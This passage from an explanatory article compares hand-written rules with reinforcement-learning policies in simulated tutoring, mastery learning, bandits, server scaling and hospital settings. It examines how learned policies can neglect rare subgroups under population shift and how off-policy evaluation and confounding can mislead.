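The population model and the policy are separate components, so Jiang and colleagues could also mismatch them one at a time. When a DQN trained on typical students used estimates from the half-and-half class, 96.3% of typical students still passed. When a DQN trained on the half-and-half class used estimates from typical students, 99.0% of a half-and-half class passed, compared with 99.5% when the estimates also came from the half-and-half class.

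Correct estimates of student mastery did not help the failing policy either. When the researchers gave the DQN trained on typical students the population model fitted to the half-and-half class, it passed 70.4% of that class, slightly fewer than before. A school that noticed its intake had changed would have gained nothing by updating only these estimates, and would have had to retrain or replace the policy.

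### Which students failed

Jiang and colleagues tested the rule on A students and D students separately, but they report only class averages for the DQN. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, uses the mixture formula to recover the DQN's results for each subgroup.

Let a and d be the percentages of A and D students who pass under the typical-trained DQN. The two shifted classes give

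0.50a + 0.50d = 71.4

0.25a + 0.75d = 58.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a − d = 52.8, so a = 97.8 and d = 45.0. The same steps applied to average reward give about 1.089 for A students and 0.709 for D students.

The next table compares these values with the results that the researchers measured directly, all with mastery and motivation hidden.

| Tutor | A students | D students |
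|---|---|---|
| Never tutor | 97.8% (1.117) | 3.8% (0.485) |
| Always tutor | 100% (1.026) | 93.6% (0.948) |
| Rule | 100% (1.071) | 95.8% (1.002) |
| DQN trained on the typical class (inferred) | 97.8% (1.089) | 45.0% (0.709) |

The DQN gave D students some help, since 45% of them passed and almost none would have passed alone. But the rule shows that about 96% could have passed. The DQN's reward on D students fell short by at least 0.29. A students passed at the same rate as they would have without tutoring, although their lower reward suggests that the DQN still took up some of their time.

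The inferred figures are approximate. If each test class had 1,000 students, as in the paper's training plots, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points for A students and 3.4 for D students. As a rough check, repeating the calculation with the results for the other population model gives 97.8% and 43.0%. As another, applying the formula to the separate A and D results for never tutoring gives a pass rate of 50.8% in a half-and-half class, where the researchers measured 47.9%. Errors of a few points would not change the main finding, because the gap between the DQN and the rule on D students is about 50 points.

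This suggests that the neglect began before the shift. The researchers did not retrain the DQN for the new classes, and in SimEdu one student's tutoring doesn't reduce anyone else's, so a D student in the typical class should have had about the same 45% chance of passing. D students were too rare in that class for their failures to show in the average. If they made up 5% of it, their failures would have lowered the overall pass rate by less than three points.

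Only 3.6% of typical students failed under the DQN. If 55% of D students failed, D students can have made up at most about 6.5% of the typical class. Without tutoring, 18.6% of typical students failed, so most of the students who needed help must have been milder cases. The DQN apparently learned to help those students quite well, but it often failed to help the students who needed it most, few of whom were in its training data.

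The tutor's procrastination could explain why the same behaviour worked for one group and not the other. In an invented example, two students start at 30% mastery, and each session closes 30% of the remaining gap to full mastery for one and 10% for the other. Three sessions bring the faster learner to 76%, just above the pass mark, but the slower one only to 49%. The slower learner would need ten sessions to pass. A tutor that waits until the last few weeks can still get the faster learner to pass, but not the slower one. The published results do not show when the DQN tutored each type of student, so this explanation is a guess.

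### Whether the reward favoured neglect

There is some evidence that neglecting D students gave the highest average reward. On typical students, the DQN earned an average reward of 1.0644 and the rule earned 1.0585, but the DQN failed 3.6% of the class and the rule failed only 0.4%. The DQN saved the other students enough free time to offset the extra failures.

That lead is too small to be strong evidence that the reward favoured the DQN's behaviour. With 1,000 test students, its standard error would be roughly 0.004, and the researchers had picked the DQN's checkpoint for its good performance. The rule's scores are also inconsistent. Its conditions are fixed, so under the same population model it should earn the same on typical students whichever class the researchers list as its training class. Yet it earned 1.0585 in one such run and 1.0196 in another, so something else must have differed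 between them. If the lower score is more representative, the DQN's lead was 0.045, and the reward favoured its behaviour much more clearly.

The uncertainty also affects the break-even share of D students, above which the rule does better. In a class of only A and D students, that share is about 6% based on the rule's directly measured subgroup scores and about 16% based on its scores from the shifted classes.

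Jiang and colleagues show the influence of the reward more clearly in an experiment that varied the weight on free time and let the tutors observe mastery and motivation. At the weight of 0.02 used in the shift tests, the DQN and a simple tutoring rule both earned a reward of 1.067. The DQN passed 97.7% of students and the rule passed 99.7%. At 0.05, the DQN earned 1.318 and passed 95.3%, while the rule earned 1.255 and passed 99.4%. Never tutoring anyone earned 1.309 at that weight, more than the rule, even though 17.5% of students failed. A developer who chose that weight would be rewarding a tutor for saving free time even when some students fail as a result.

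At the lower weight, though, constant tutoring nearly doubled a D student's reward, so abandoning a student known to be a D student would not have raised the reward. Judging by how the untutored reward rises with the weight, a student left alone for the whole course collects only about 0.2 in free time, a third of the pass bonus. A policy that followed the rule for D students and the DQN for everyone else would have earned more than either. If D students were 5% of the class, it would have added about 0.015 to the DQN's average.

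So the DQN must have had trouble recognising D students, or training must have failed to find the better policy. Some other results suggest that training was at fault. In a version of the course where the tutor could see both mastery and motivation, a DQN trained on typical students passed only 92.1% of them and earned a reward of 1.0608. The rule, with the same information, passed 99.7% and earned 1.0657. Hidden information cannot explain that DQN's failures, and neither can the reward, which was higher for the rule. However, the researchers did not test this DQN on D students, so the students it failed may have been of another kind.

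Jiang and colleagues report nine DQNs trained on typical students, one for each combination of three levels of visibility and three sets of actions. Five of them passed fewer than 95% of the class, while the rule passed at least 99.5% at every level of visibility. The DQN in the shift test was therefore not unusually prone to failing students. Eight of the nine had average rewards between 1.047 and 1.072, so average reward did little to distinguish a DQN that passed nearly everybody from one that failed one student in thirteen.

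One of those nine had the full set of actions, including probing, but could not observe mastery or motivation. It earned a reward of 1.0571 and passed 99.7% of typical students. The DQN that later failed the harder classes earned 1.0644 and passed 96.4%. A developer choosing by reward alone would have picked the second. No published test shows how the first would have performed with more D students.

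Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes predictors that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently on targeted stress tests, sometimes because of a choice as arbitrary as the random seed. A class made up mostly of D students is one such stress test.

### How fair the comparison was

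The rule in the shift test could probe students, but the DQN apparently could not. Jiang and colleagues do not say this alongside the shift results, though the DQN's scores on the two training classes match, to the last digit, those of the DQN without probing in their hidden-information tests. Being able to check on a quiet student is an advantage, so the results do not isolate the difference between learning a policy and writing one.

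The lack of probing cannot explain the whole failure, because the DQN trained on the half-and-half class could not probe either and still passed 99% of the hardest class. Early tutoring sessions also show which students are struggling, without a separate quiz.

A policy can also be robust without learning much about its students. One that tutored everybody at every opportunity, with study-skills help but no probes, passed 99.5% of the half-and-half class with mastery and motivation hidden. On typical students it scored 1.0158, about 0.049 less than the DQN trained on them. This policy is robust to the shift because it treats every student as needing help. The 85% rule does so to a lesser degree, since it keeps tutoring until there is evidence that it should stop.

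The researchers compared a rule and a DQN when neither could probe, in a longer course with four concepts and equal numbers of A and D students. Under all four exam schedules they tried, the DQN earned 0.03 to 0.05 more reward but passed 1 to 4 percentage points fewer students. With only a final exam, for example, the DQN earned a reward of 1.078 and passed 97.4% of students, while the rule earned 1.024 and passed 99.7%. These tests did not change the class, so they don't measure robustness, but they show that a DQN could beat a rule on the stated objective when both had the same actions.

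The choice of DQN is a more serious problem. Jiang and colleagues describe training as very unstable. In the example they plot, the training loss had mostly settled within 25 epochs, but the reward kept fluctuating. They therefore chose the best checkpoint using a weighted average of mean reward, median reward and pass rate. The median is almost useless for protecting a subgroup of this size, because it would barely move if every D student failed. The pass rate counts their failures, but only in proportion to their share of the class.

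Picking the best of many noisy scores also makes a learned policy look better than it is, and a fixed rule gets no such benefit. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how large this effect can be on a set of Atari games. A rival method's developers had reported its best results during training. Scoring another method the same way put it far ahead of the rival's published score, and the change in scoring made a bigger difference than the actual gap between the methods. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, found in simulated control tasks that common ways of choosing a checkpoint can also miss the best policy reached during training. They recommend choosing the checkpoint in a separate validation stage. For SimEdu, a validation class of only D students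 would have revealed the 45% pass rate.

The shift test also reports one DQN for each training class, with no range over repeated training runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained identically configured agents many times and found large differences between runs. On one control task, about 30% of the runs of a popular policy-gradient method failed. DQNs also varied a great deal on some Atari games. Another DQN trained on the same typical class might therefore have passed far more or far fewer D students.

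Even two checkpoints from the same training run can treat students differently. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that a few training updates can change a DQN's preferred action in a large fraction of states. In SimEdu, tutoring now and tutoring later can have similar predicted rewards for most students, so small changes in the network could plausibly switch a D student from early to late help with little effect on the average.

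Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the instability to partial observability, and some of it to the sudden loss of reward just below the pass mark. Gözel (2026) gives theoretical support for the first explanation in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, which analyses a control problem simple enough to solve exactly. The best policy available to the agent performed only 10.4% worse than an ideal controller with full information, but the policy it learned was far worse. Giving the agent a memory of past observations did not help. That agent used a different learning method from a DQN, and the DQNs in SimEdu let students fail even under full observability, so partial observability is at most part of the explanation there.

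The DQNs that could probe were even less stable. The researchers suggest that extra actions lengthen training, and that a probe changes the student's state so little that the policy can get stuck probing. They acknowledge that these agents probably needed more tuning and longer training. The shift result is therefore good evidence about the DQN they trained but weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning could achieve in the same classroom.

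### What the simulation assumes

Jiang and colleagues drew on teaching experience to decide how the simulated students learn, and did not fit the simulator to student records. Figures such as the 45% pass rate for D students therefore describe the simulator, not any actual school.

Some design choices in SimEdu favour a rule that tutors generously. Tutoring never lowers mastery, and students never forget what they have learned, so early help keeps its full value until the exam. Total tutoring hours are also unlimited, so the rule does not need to ration help in the class with 75% D students.

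The designers also set up the basic course so that D students could pass with enough help. In the four-concept course, only 46.7% of D students passed with constant tutoring, even when the tutor could see everything. The shift tests used only the basic course. A rule that tutors one concept until it reaches 85% might do much worse with slow learners who have several concepts to master before the same deadline, because it would also need a way to choose which concept to leave unfinished.

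## Other simulations comparing rules with learned policies

The 85% rule in SimEdu still worked with harder classes because it responds to a measurement of each student, whatever the mix of the class. A rule that does not measure students, such as "give everyone ten exercises", does not adapt.

A threshold still depends on assumptions about users, though. Whoever set it had some kind of student in mind, and a separate calculation converts each student's answers into the number compared with the threshold. If the assumed student or the calculation is wrong for a subgroup, the rule will stop helping that subgroup too early, however common or rare it is. Simulations of software that decides when a student has practised a skill enough show how this happens.

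### One model for slow and fast learners

Such software often relies on knowledge tracing, which uses a student's answers to estimate whether the student has learned a skill. In the most common version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, a student either knows the skill or does not. The model has four parameters:

- L₀, the probability that the student knows the skill at the start;
- T, the learning rate, which is the probability that one exercise teaches the skill to a student who lacks it;
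- G, the probability of guessing correctly without the skill;
- S, the probability of slipping, or answering wrongly despite having the skill.

Let p be the current probability that the student knows the skill. A correct answer changes it to

p′ = p(1 − S) / [p(1 − S) + (1 − p)G]

and a wrong answer changes it to

p′ = pS / [pS + (1 − p)(1 − G)]

The model then allows for learning during the exercise:

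p″ = p′ + (1 − p′)T

Practice stops once this probability passes a threshold, typically 95%. The tutoring system Lynnette uses that figure, according to *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* (2025).

Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated slow learners with a learning rate of 0.05 and fast learners with a rate of 0.3. The groups were otherwise identical, with no student knowing the skill at the start and guess and slip rates of 20%. Slow learners need 20 exercises on average to learn the skill, and fast learners need just over three. Doroudi and Brunskill then fitted a single model to 200 students drawn from both groups, as a developer would if they could not tell the groups apart. The model's learning rate was 0.096, which corresponds to about ten exercises.

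That rate is too high for slow learners, so the model gives too much credit to their lucky guesses. Suppose a student gets a long run of exercises wrong and then two right. The formulas give the following estimates, which are not in the paper:

| Model | Probability of knowing the skill after the errors | After two correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow learners (T = 0.05) | 7% | 61% |
| Both groups together (T = 0.096) | 13% | 76% |
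| Fast learners (T = 0.3) | 40% | 96% |

Under the fast-learner model, the student has passed the 95% threshold, so practice ends. Under the slow-learner model, the same answers leave plenty of doubt. The model fitted to both groups falls between these two, so it ends practice too early for some slow learners and too late for fast learners.

Doroudi and Brunskill tested this model and several alternatives on 5,000 simulated students of each type. Extra practice here means the average number of exercises students did after learning the skill.

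| When practice stops | Slow learners left without the skill | Fast learners left without the skill | Extra practice (slow / fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model fitted to both groups | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 / 5.1 |
| The correct model for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 / 3.3 |
| Three correct in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 / 4.4 |
| Five correct in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 / 9.8 |

The fitted model's failure is fairly mild. With a 95% threshold, about 5% of students are expected to move on without the skill, and the rate for slow learners is only slightly higher. Giving everyone the same number of exercises would take about 46 extra exercises per student to achieve an equally small gap. But the researchers point out that small gaps can build up over a course. If a course had ten skills and students failed each one independently at these rates, only 57% of slow learners would finish with all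 ten, compared with 97% of fast learners.

### Why a simple streak rule also fails slow learners

The "three correct in a row" rule uses no fitted model or training population, yet it left a wider gap than knowledge tracing did. This matters in practice because the online mathematics platform ASSISTments has used the rule.

The gap comes from lucky guesses. A student without the skill has a 0.8% chance of guessing any three given answers correctly. A fast learner does only about three exercises before learning the skill, while a slow learner does about twenty and so has more chances for a lucky streak. The calculated failure rate is about 10% for slow learners and 1% for fast ones, which matches the simulation. Requiring five correct answers makes a lucky streak 25 times less likely, but it also roughly doubles the extra practice for both groups.

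The rule treats a slow learner the same way in every class, but its average result depends on the share of slow learners. In a class with 10% slow learners, 1.8% of students would move on without the skill, compared with 8% in a class with 75%. A developer who saw only the first class might reasonably conclude that the rule worked well, so the average result of a hand-written rule can hide a shortfall for a small subgroup just as that of a learned policy can.

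### A stricter threshold or a better estimate

Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, extended these simulations to a more severe population shift. When they taught slow learners with the fast-learner model, only 61% learned a single skill, compared with 97.5% of fast learners.

Raising the threshold can fix this, but it also makes fast learners practice more. In a version with 20 skills, slow learners acquired 64% of the skills at the usual 95% threshold and 95% at a threshold of 99.8%. The stricter threshold raised the fast learners' total practice from about 121 exercises to 175. Constant tutoring in SimEdu similarly took up the time of students who did not need the extra help.

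Tschiatschek and colleagues also tried estimating each student's learning speed. Their method first gives the slow and fast models equal weight, then shifts weight towards whichever better fits the student's answers. With 20 skills, slow and fast learners both learned about 97% of them, and fast learners again needed only about 120 exercises. The method worked better with more skills because it assumes that a student learns every skill at the same speed, so it can use the estimate from one skill on the next.

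The method also worked fairly well for students who learned at an intermediate speed, which neither model described. With it, they acquired 94% of the 20 skills, compared with 92% under the fast-learner model and 98% under a model with the correct speed. But their speed lay between two that the method included, so students slower than any it included would be a harder test.

In a further experiment, Tschiatschek and colleagues showed that checking prediction accuracy by group can miss this kind of problem. They built a model that predicted answers about equally well for two groups, by a standard measure of how well predictions separate correct answers from incorrect ones. A tutor using that model taught one group 75% of the skills and the other only 29%. The correct models were not equally accurate for the two groups, but tutors using them taught both groups about 96% of the skills.

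### The price of tuning for one kind of student

*A Comparison of Automatic Teaching Strategies for Heterogeneous Student Populations* (Clément, Oudeyer and Lopes, 2016) compared two ways for a tutor to choose what to teach next in a course with six skills, some of them prerequisites for others. One was a planner that calculated the best long-term teaching sequence for a specified type of student. The other was a bandit, a method that tries different options and increasingly favours those that have worked.

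The bandit combined learning with hand-written rules. It offered more of the exercises on which a student had recently made progress, and it used thresholds to decide when to introduce an activity or drop one. One version used thresholds optimised for a particular type of student. Another kept the thresholds from an earlier classroom study, which had mostly been set by hand with a teaching expert's help.

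When all 600 simulated students matched the type the methods were designed for, the planner did best, the optimised bandit came close, and the hand-set bandit was slowest. In classes where students needed to learn the skills in substantially different sequences, the methods did not differ significantly after 50 steps, but after 200 the hand-set bandit had the highest average mastery.

The two bandits used the same learning algorithm, so learning alone cannot explain why one was more robust. The optimised version was less flexible because its thresholds suited one kind of student too closely. The hand-set version's advantage also depended on how much the students differed. In a class whose students needed similar sequences, it started more slowly and caught up with the optimised version only by step 200.

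### When student features help a minority

A bandit can also learn which version of a lesson or hint to show each new student, but it must decide how far evidence from one group applies to another. *Getting too personal(ized)* (Li, Yee and colleagues, 2023) simulated this choice with minority groups making up 10% to 50% of students. It compared a bandit that ignored student characteristics with one that used them as features, such as whether a student had taken a certain earlier course.

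Both bandits assigned 250 students, one at a time, to one of two versions and recorded whether each student succeeded. They used Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible success rates for each version, draws one value from each range and picks the version with the higher value. A version with little evidence has a wide range, so the bandit still picks it sometimes.

In one scenario, each group had a 60% chance of success with one version and a 40% chance with the other, but the better version was different for the two groups. When the minority made up 10% of students, the bandit without features gave them their better version only 15% of the time, because it had learned what worked for the majority. Adding the one relevant feature raised that figure to 57%. By the mixture formula, the minority's success rate would rise from 43% to about 51%, still well short of the 60% they would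 reach if they always got their better version.

Adding four irrelevant features cut the figure to just under half, about the level of chance. A class of 250 contains only about 25 minority students, and the bandit had to learn from their results which of five features mattered.

In other scenarios the same version was best for everyone, and giving the bandit student features made the results worse. It had to learn partly separate answers for each group, so it could make less use of the majority's results to help the minority, and smaller minorities lost more. With ten features, the bandit also treated similar students very differently. Among students who differed only in irrelevant characteristics, the gap between the highest and lowest chance of getting a given version averaged 64 to 87 percentage points.

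So a feature helps a small group when the group needs a different action and the bandit has data on enough of its members to learn this. Deciding whether to include such a feature requires some evidence that the group's needs differ, which a low average score does not provide.

Li and colleagues also resampled records from two ASSISTments experiments, which covered 320 and 129 students. They divided students into four equal groups by previous score and ran the bandits on two measures of success for each experiment, giving four tests. Using previous scores helped at least one group in every test and raised the overall average in three. In one test the weakest students gained most, because the version that was best on average was worse for them. In another the strongest students gained 0.044 in average reward, while the average for everyone fell by less than 0.005.

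The order in which students arrive can also cause problems. Li and colleagues note that struggling students may finish their homework later than others, so a bandit may learn mostly from stronger students at first. The population then shifts while the bandit is still learning.

### A computing benchmark where the rule was cheaper

Outside education, *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a rule with six reinforcement learning methods for deciding how many copies of an online service to run as the number of requests changed. Running more copies costs more, but running too few causes slow responses or errors, which the benchmark counts as violations.

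The rule multiplies the current number of copies by processor use divided by 70%, then rounds up. If two copies are running at 90%, the result is three. The researchers trained each learned policy on one traffic pattern, a random walk called "variable", and tested it on that pattern and five others without retraining. The table gives average violations for the rule and for PPO over five runs.

| Traffic | Rule | PPO |
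|---|---|---|
| Variable (PPO's training pattern) | 10.8 | 12.6 |
| Constant, periodic or steadily rising | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bursty | 30.0 | 13.7 |
| One sudden spike | 15.0 | 19.1 |

The paper attributes the rule's strength under shift to the fact that it "simply does not overfit". This is true only in the narrow sense that nobody trained the rule on any traffic. Its violations still nearly tripled from variable to bursty traffic, while PPO's barely changed. A rule that was never fitted to a population can still depend on conditions that don't hold in a new one. This rule reacts to processor use after it has risen, which works when demand changes gradually but fails when demand jumps.

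The table also contradicts the abstract's statement that the rule does worse than the best learned policies on sudden spikes. The rule had 15.0 violations, fewer than the average for any learned method, although the learned methods' results varied so much between runs that the difference may be noise.

The rule was the cheapest acceptable policy on all six patterns. DDPG, a learned method, cost less by running a single copy throughout, but it caused hundreds of violations on most patterns, so the researchers excluded it from the cost ranking. On bursty traffic, PPO cost 24% more than the rule, so part of its advantage may come from keeping more spare capacity. A rule with a target below 70% could also do this. The benchmark includes only the 70% target and therefore cannot separate the benefit of learning from that of a larger safety margin.

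Two other details weaken the comparison. Zhang and colleagues calibrated the simulator around the load at which this rule adds capacity, which may favour the rule. They also define a violation as a step with slow responses or too many errors, yet they report up to 989 violations in tests of 240 steps, so the units of these counts are unclear, although the counts can still rank the policies.

### A heart clinic where the learned policy held up

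In *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab*, Sun, Tierney and colleagues (2026) simulated a children's hospital laboratory that performs heart ultrasounds. They based it on one week of records covering 184 patients. Each simulated day had 38 appointments, seven rooms and up to six sonographers to carry out the scans. Fetal scans required the one suitable room and a sonographer with the right training.

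The researchers trained a more elaborate DQN to assign patients to rooms and staff. They compared it with several rules, including one that served on-time patients first, then late ones, then early ones. Over 365 simulated days, average waiting times were similar. Given the same sequence of situations, this rule and the DQN made identical choices on more than 80% of days. The DQN did worse after 5 p.m., when it incurred larger penalties for patients still waiting.

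The DQN also continued to perform well under several shifts without retraining. Sun and colleagues raised the share of patients who missed appointments from 10% to 40%, changed the length of scans, and made arrival times more or less variable. Waiting times followed much the same pattern under the DQN and the rule, probably because both had information on how many patients were waiting and which rooms and staff were free. A learned policy can be as flexible as a rule if its inputs reflect the effects of a shift and it has learned to respond to them.

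This test was milder than SimEdu's. More missed appointments make the clinic's job easier, and the researchers did not change the share of fetal patients. Those patients waited longer than others under every policy compared, even policies that reserved a room and a sonographer for them. With only four rooms and three sonographers, the DQN's waiting times were between those of the better and worse rules. As in SimEdu's shift test, the results for each setting come from a single training run.

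### What simulations can and cannot establish

A simulation can isolate a cause. Doroudi and Brunskill's slow and fast learners differed only in learning rate, so that difference must have caused the gap between them. Researchers can also run the same simulated class under every policy and check which students have really learned the skill, something schools cannot observe directly.

These conclusions hold only for students who learn as the simulated ones do. Doroudi and Brunskill repeated their tests with students who improved a little with each exercise instead of learning a skill all at once. When knowledge tracing stopped their practice, slow learners were answering only 49% of questions correctly and fast learners 60%. The fitted model had a slip rate of 41%, so many wrong answers counted as careless mistakes by students who had supposedly learned the skill.

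The remedies that had worked before no longer closed the gap between the groups. Fitting a separate model to each group left it at 11 percentage points, and "five correct in a row" left it at 9. A method built on gradual learning brought both groups to about 95%. Under the same method, nearly all of the original all-at-once learners learned the skill, but the slow learners did 19 extra exercises on average. The choice of method therefore depends on how real students learn.

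Khan Academy records cited by Doroudi and Brunskill suggest that the all-at-once model is too simple. Among students who had answered ten questions correctly in a row, those who had taken longer to reach that streak were more likely to miss the next question. In the original simulation, students would almost never guess ten answers correctly in a row, so practically all students with such a streak would know the skill and have the same chance of missing the next question.

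Basing a simulator on real data helps. *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning* (2026), for example, uses learning parameters estimated from student records. But simulators that fit the records equally well can still give different estimates of what students learn. *EVOL* (2026) used four retrained copies of a simulator to test policies that recommend sequences of exercises. The copies predicted students' answers about as accurately as the original, but their estimates of how mastery developed had a correlation of only 0.62. Every policy did worse on the copies, although the ranking of the best ones stayed the same.

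The choice of simulated student can determine whether training helps. *StudentSim* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a chess tutor with rewards from different simulated students. The tutor improved when the simulator had been trained to behave like real students. When a general-purpose language model simulated the student, the tutor became less accurate than it had been before reinforcement learning and made more severe factual errors.

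A policy that performs best in simulation may bring no benefit in a classroom. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) calls experiments the gold standard for comparing teaching methods, and warns that new methods often fail to improve learning when researchers test them this way.

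## Evidence from records of past decisions

Schools and hospitals are reluctant to try an unproven policy on people, but they have records of past decisions and their outcomes. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how a different policy would have performed. It works best when the new policy mostly agrees with past practice and the records show why staff treated some people differently. Both conditions often fail for harder subgroups.

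### Weighting the records

The basic method gives more weight to people who happened to receive the treatment that the new policy would have chosen. Person i's weight is

w_i = Π_t π(a_t | s_t) / μ(a_t | s_t)

Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action at step t, μ(a_t | s_t) is the same probability under past practice, and Π_t multiplies the ratios over all steps. The new policy's estimated value is a weighted average of the recorded total rewards, G_i:

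V̂(π) = Σ_i w_i G_i / Σ_i w_i

The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted people would provide the same amount of evidence:

ESS = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

It equals the number of people when all weights are equal, and falls to one when a single person has all the weight.

Suppose the invented tutoring service has records of 950 easy users and 50 hard ones, and its staff tutored a random 10% of each group. The new policy would tutor every hard user and no easy ones, so it matches the staff's decisions for only 855 easy users and five hard ones. Each matching easy user gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, each matching hard user gets 10, and everyone else gets zero. With the earlier rewards of 1.10 for untutored easy users and 1.00 for tutored hard users, the estimated value is 1.095, which is correct.

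The effective sample size is about 643 overall but only five for hard users. If one of those five had earned 0.40 instead of 1.00, the estimated value for hard users would drop from 1.00 to 0.88, while the overall estimate would drop only from 1.095 to 1.089.

Those five people affect the estimate much more when the population shifts. To estimate the policy's value when 75% of users are hard, an analyst must multiply each hard user's weight by 15 and each easy user's by about 0.26. The effective sample size then falls from 643 to about nine, and the one bad result lowers the estimated average from 1.025 to 0.935.

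An analyst may not know the new population mix. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Off-Policy Evaluation via Human Inputs*, ask experts which features of the population could change, then calculate the policy's lowest value across all changes in those features up to a set size. They found that allowing every feature to change makes the estimates needlessly pessimistic. The size limit must still be large enough to cover the actual change, which in the tutoring example means allowing a group's share to grow fifteenfold.

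### How quickly the evidence runs out

Weights multiply over repeated decisions, so the amount of usable evidence falls quickly. If past staff had a 50% chance of matching the new policy's decision each week, only about one student in 1,000 would have a record that matched the policy for ten weeks.

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, the policies chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drug doses. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. The table gives averages over 50 random splits of the data.

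| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Past practice | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment for similar patients | 74.1 | 64.1 |
| One of the three most common treatments | 75.1 | 628.9 |
| DQN | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that choosing treatments at random would save almost 99% of patients. The DQN's high score is no more trustworthy, since it also depends on an effective sample size of fewer than two patients. Matsson and colleagues recommend policies that stay close to common practice because researchers can at least evaluate them. This restriction disadvantages a neglected subgroup, since the help it needs may be what past staff rarely gave.

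Fitted Q-evaluation avoids these weights by training a separate model to predict the rewards that the new policy would earn, but it still has to extrapolate when the records contain few examples of the policy's chosen actions. This matters in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a study of drugs that remove excess fluid, because its learned policy had an especially large estimated benefit among the patients for whom it differed most from clinicians. These patients may have had the most to gain, but past records provide the least direct evidence of how the policy would affect them.

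Data preparation can cause further errors. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) used a diabetes simulator to study the common practice of grouping patient data into fixed time intervals. The grouping made learned policies perform worse in live use, and standard off-policy evaluation could fail to detect the drop.

### When severity looks like a treatment effect

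Even a large sample can mislead if staff chose whom to help for reasons missing from the records. Suppose a school has 100 weak students, half slightly behind and half far behind. Without tutoring, 50% of the first group and 10% of the second would pass. Tutoring raises every student's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. Staff tutor 50 of the students, but the records do not show how far behind anyone was.

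| Students tutored | Pass rate with tutoring | Pass rate without | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 far behind, 10 slightly behind | 38% | 42% | −4 points |
| 10 far behind, 40 slightly behind | 62% | 18% | +44 points |

The same tutoring looks slightly harmful in one school and extremely effective in the other. Importance weighting cannot correct this when the records omit severity, because it gives every tutored student the same weight. If the records included severity, weighting would recover the true pass rates of 50% with tutoring and 30% without.

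A false difference between subgroups can arise in the same way. Teachers may refer the weak students who are furthest behind, while the most motivated strong students volunteer. Tutoring could then appear to harm weak students and benefit strong ones, even if it helped both equally. Medical researchers call this problem confounding by severity or, more generally, confounding by indication.

Rhee (2026), of the company JLK, investigated the robustness of learned policies in stroke care in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, using records of 44,894 patients from a registry covering 20 South Korean hospitals. The policies chose among six drug strategies for preventing blood clots. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, with a penalty if the patient deteriorated soon after the stroke.

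One learned policy appeared to beat physicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), about 6% of the smallest difference that matters clinically. The gain also passed a standard check on how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to explain it away. Rhee then subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's condition on admission, so that the reward measured whether patients did better or worse than expected. The estimated gain fell to 0.0025, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.007. The estimate for disability after one year fell from a gain of 0.0133 to a loss of 0.0004.

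In an exact evaluation, this adjustment should not change the difference between two policies, because subtracting a patient's expected outcome lowers the value of every policy by the same amount for that patient. The drop therefore suggests that the original estimate included some effects of severity as if they were effects of treatment, although retraining on the adjusted reward could also have changed the policy. Rhee describes the adjustment as a diagnostic test, not a cure for confounding, and estimates that it could remove up to 27% of a real benefit.

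The estimates were unstable. Adjusting the three-month outcome but not the early deterioration penalty turned the gain of 0.0101 into a loss of 0.0065. The effective sample size for importance weighting was 0.21% of the records.

The checks supported some subgroup results more than others. In estimates from a separate method, treatment effects were 4.6 times as large for severe strokes as for mild ones, which Rhee presents as a hypothesis for a trial. Before the adjustment, hospitals whose physicians disagreed more with the policy appeared to have more to gain from it. After the adjustment, the correlation between agreement and estimated gain went from −0.50 to −0.03.

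A related check is whether weighting makes patients who received different treatments similar in their other characteristics. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied it to the sepsis data and problem definition that many earlier studies had used. Treatment sequences could last 18 steps, but the estimates varied wildly by the fourth or fifth. They conclude that either the existing studies have a high risk of bias or the available checks do not work for such long sequences. Either way, the studies have not shown that their results are statistically robust.

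### Moving a treatment policy to other hospitals

Testing a policy on another hospital's records exposes it to a real population shift, although the policy still doesn't guide anyone's treatment. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report the largest such test discussed here. They trained a policy on the records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals to decide when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, the usual first drug for raising dangerously low blood pressure. They then evaluated it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

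The new patients were receiving more norepinephrine at the start, with a median dose two to five times that in California. Clinicians gave vasopressin to about 20% of patients in one database and almost half in another. The policy's recommendations changed little, and it recommended vasopressin for 87% to 89% of patients in each of the three external databases.

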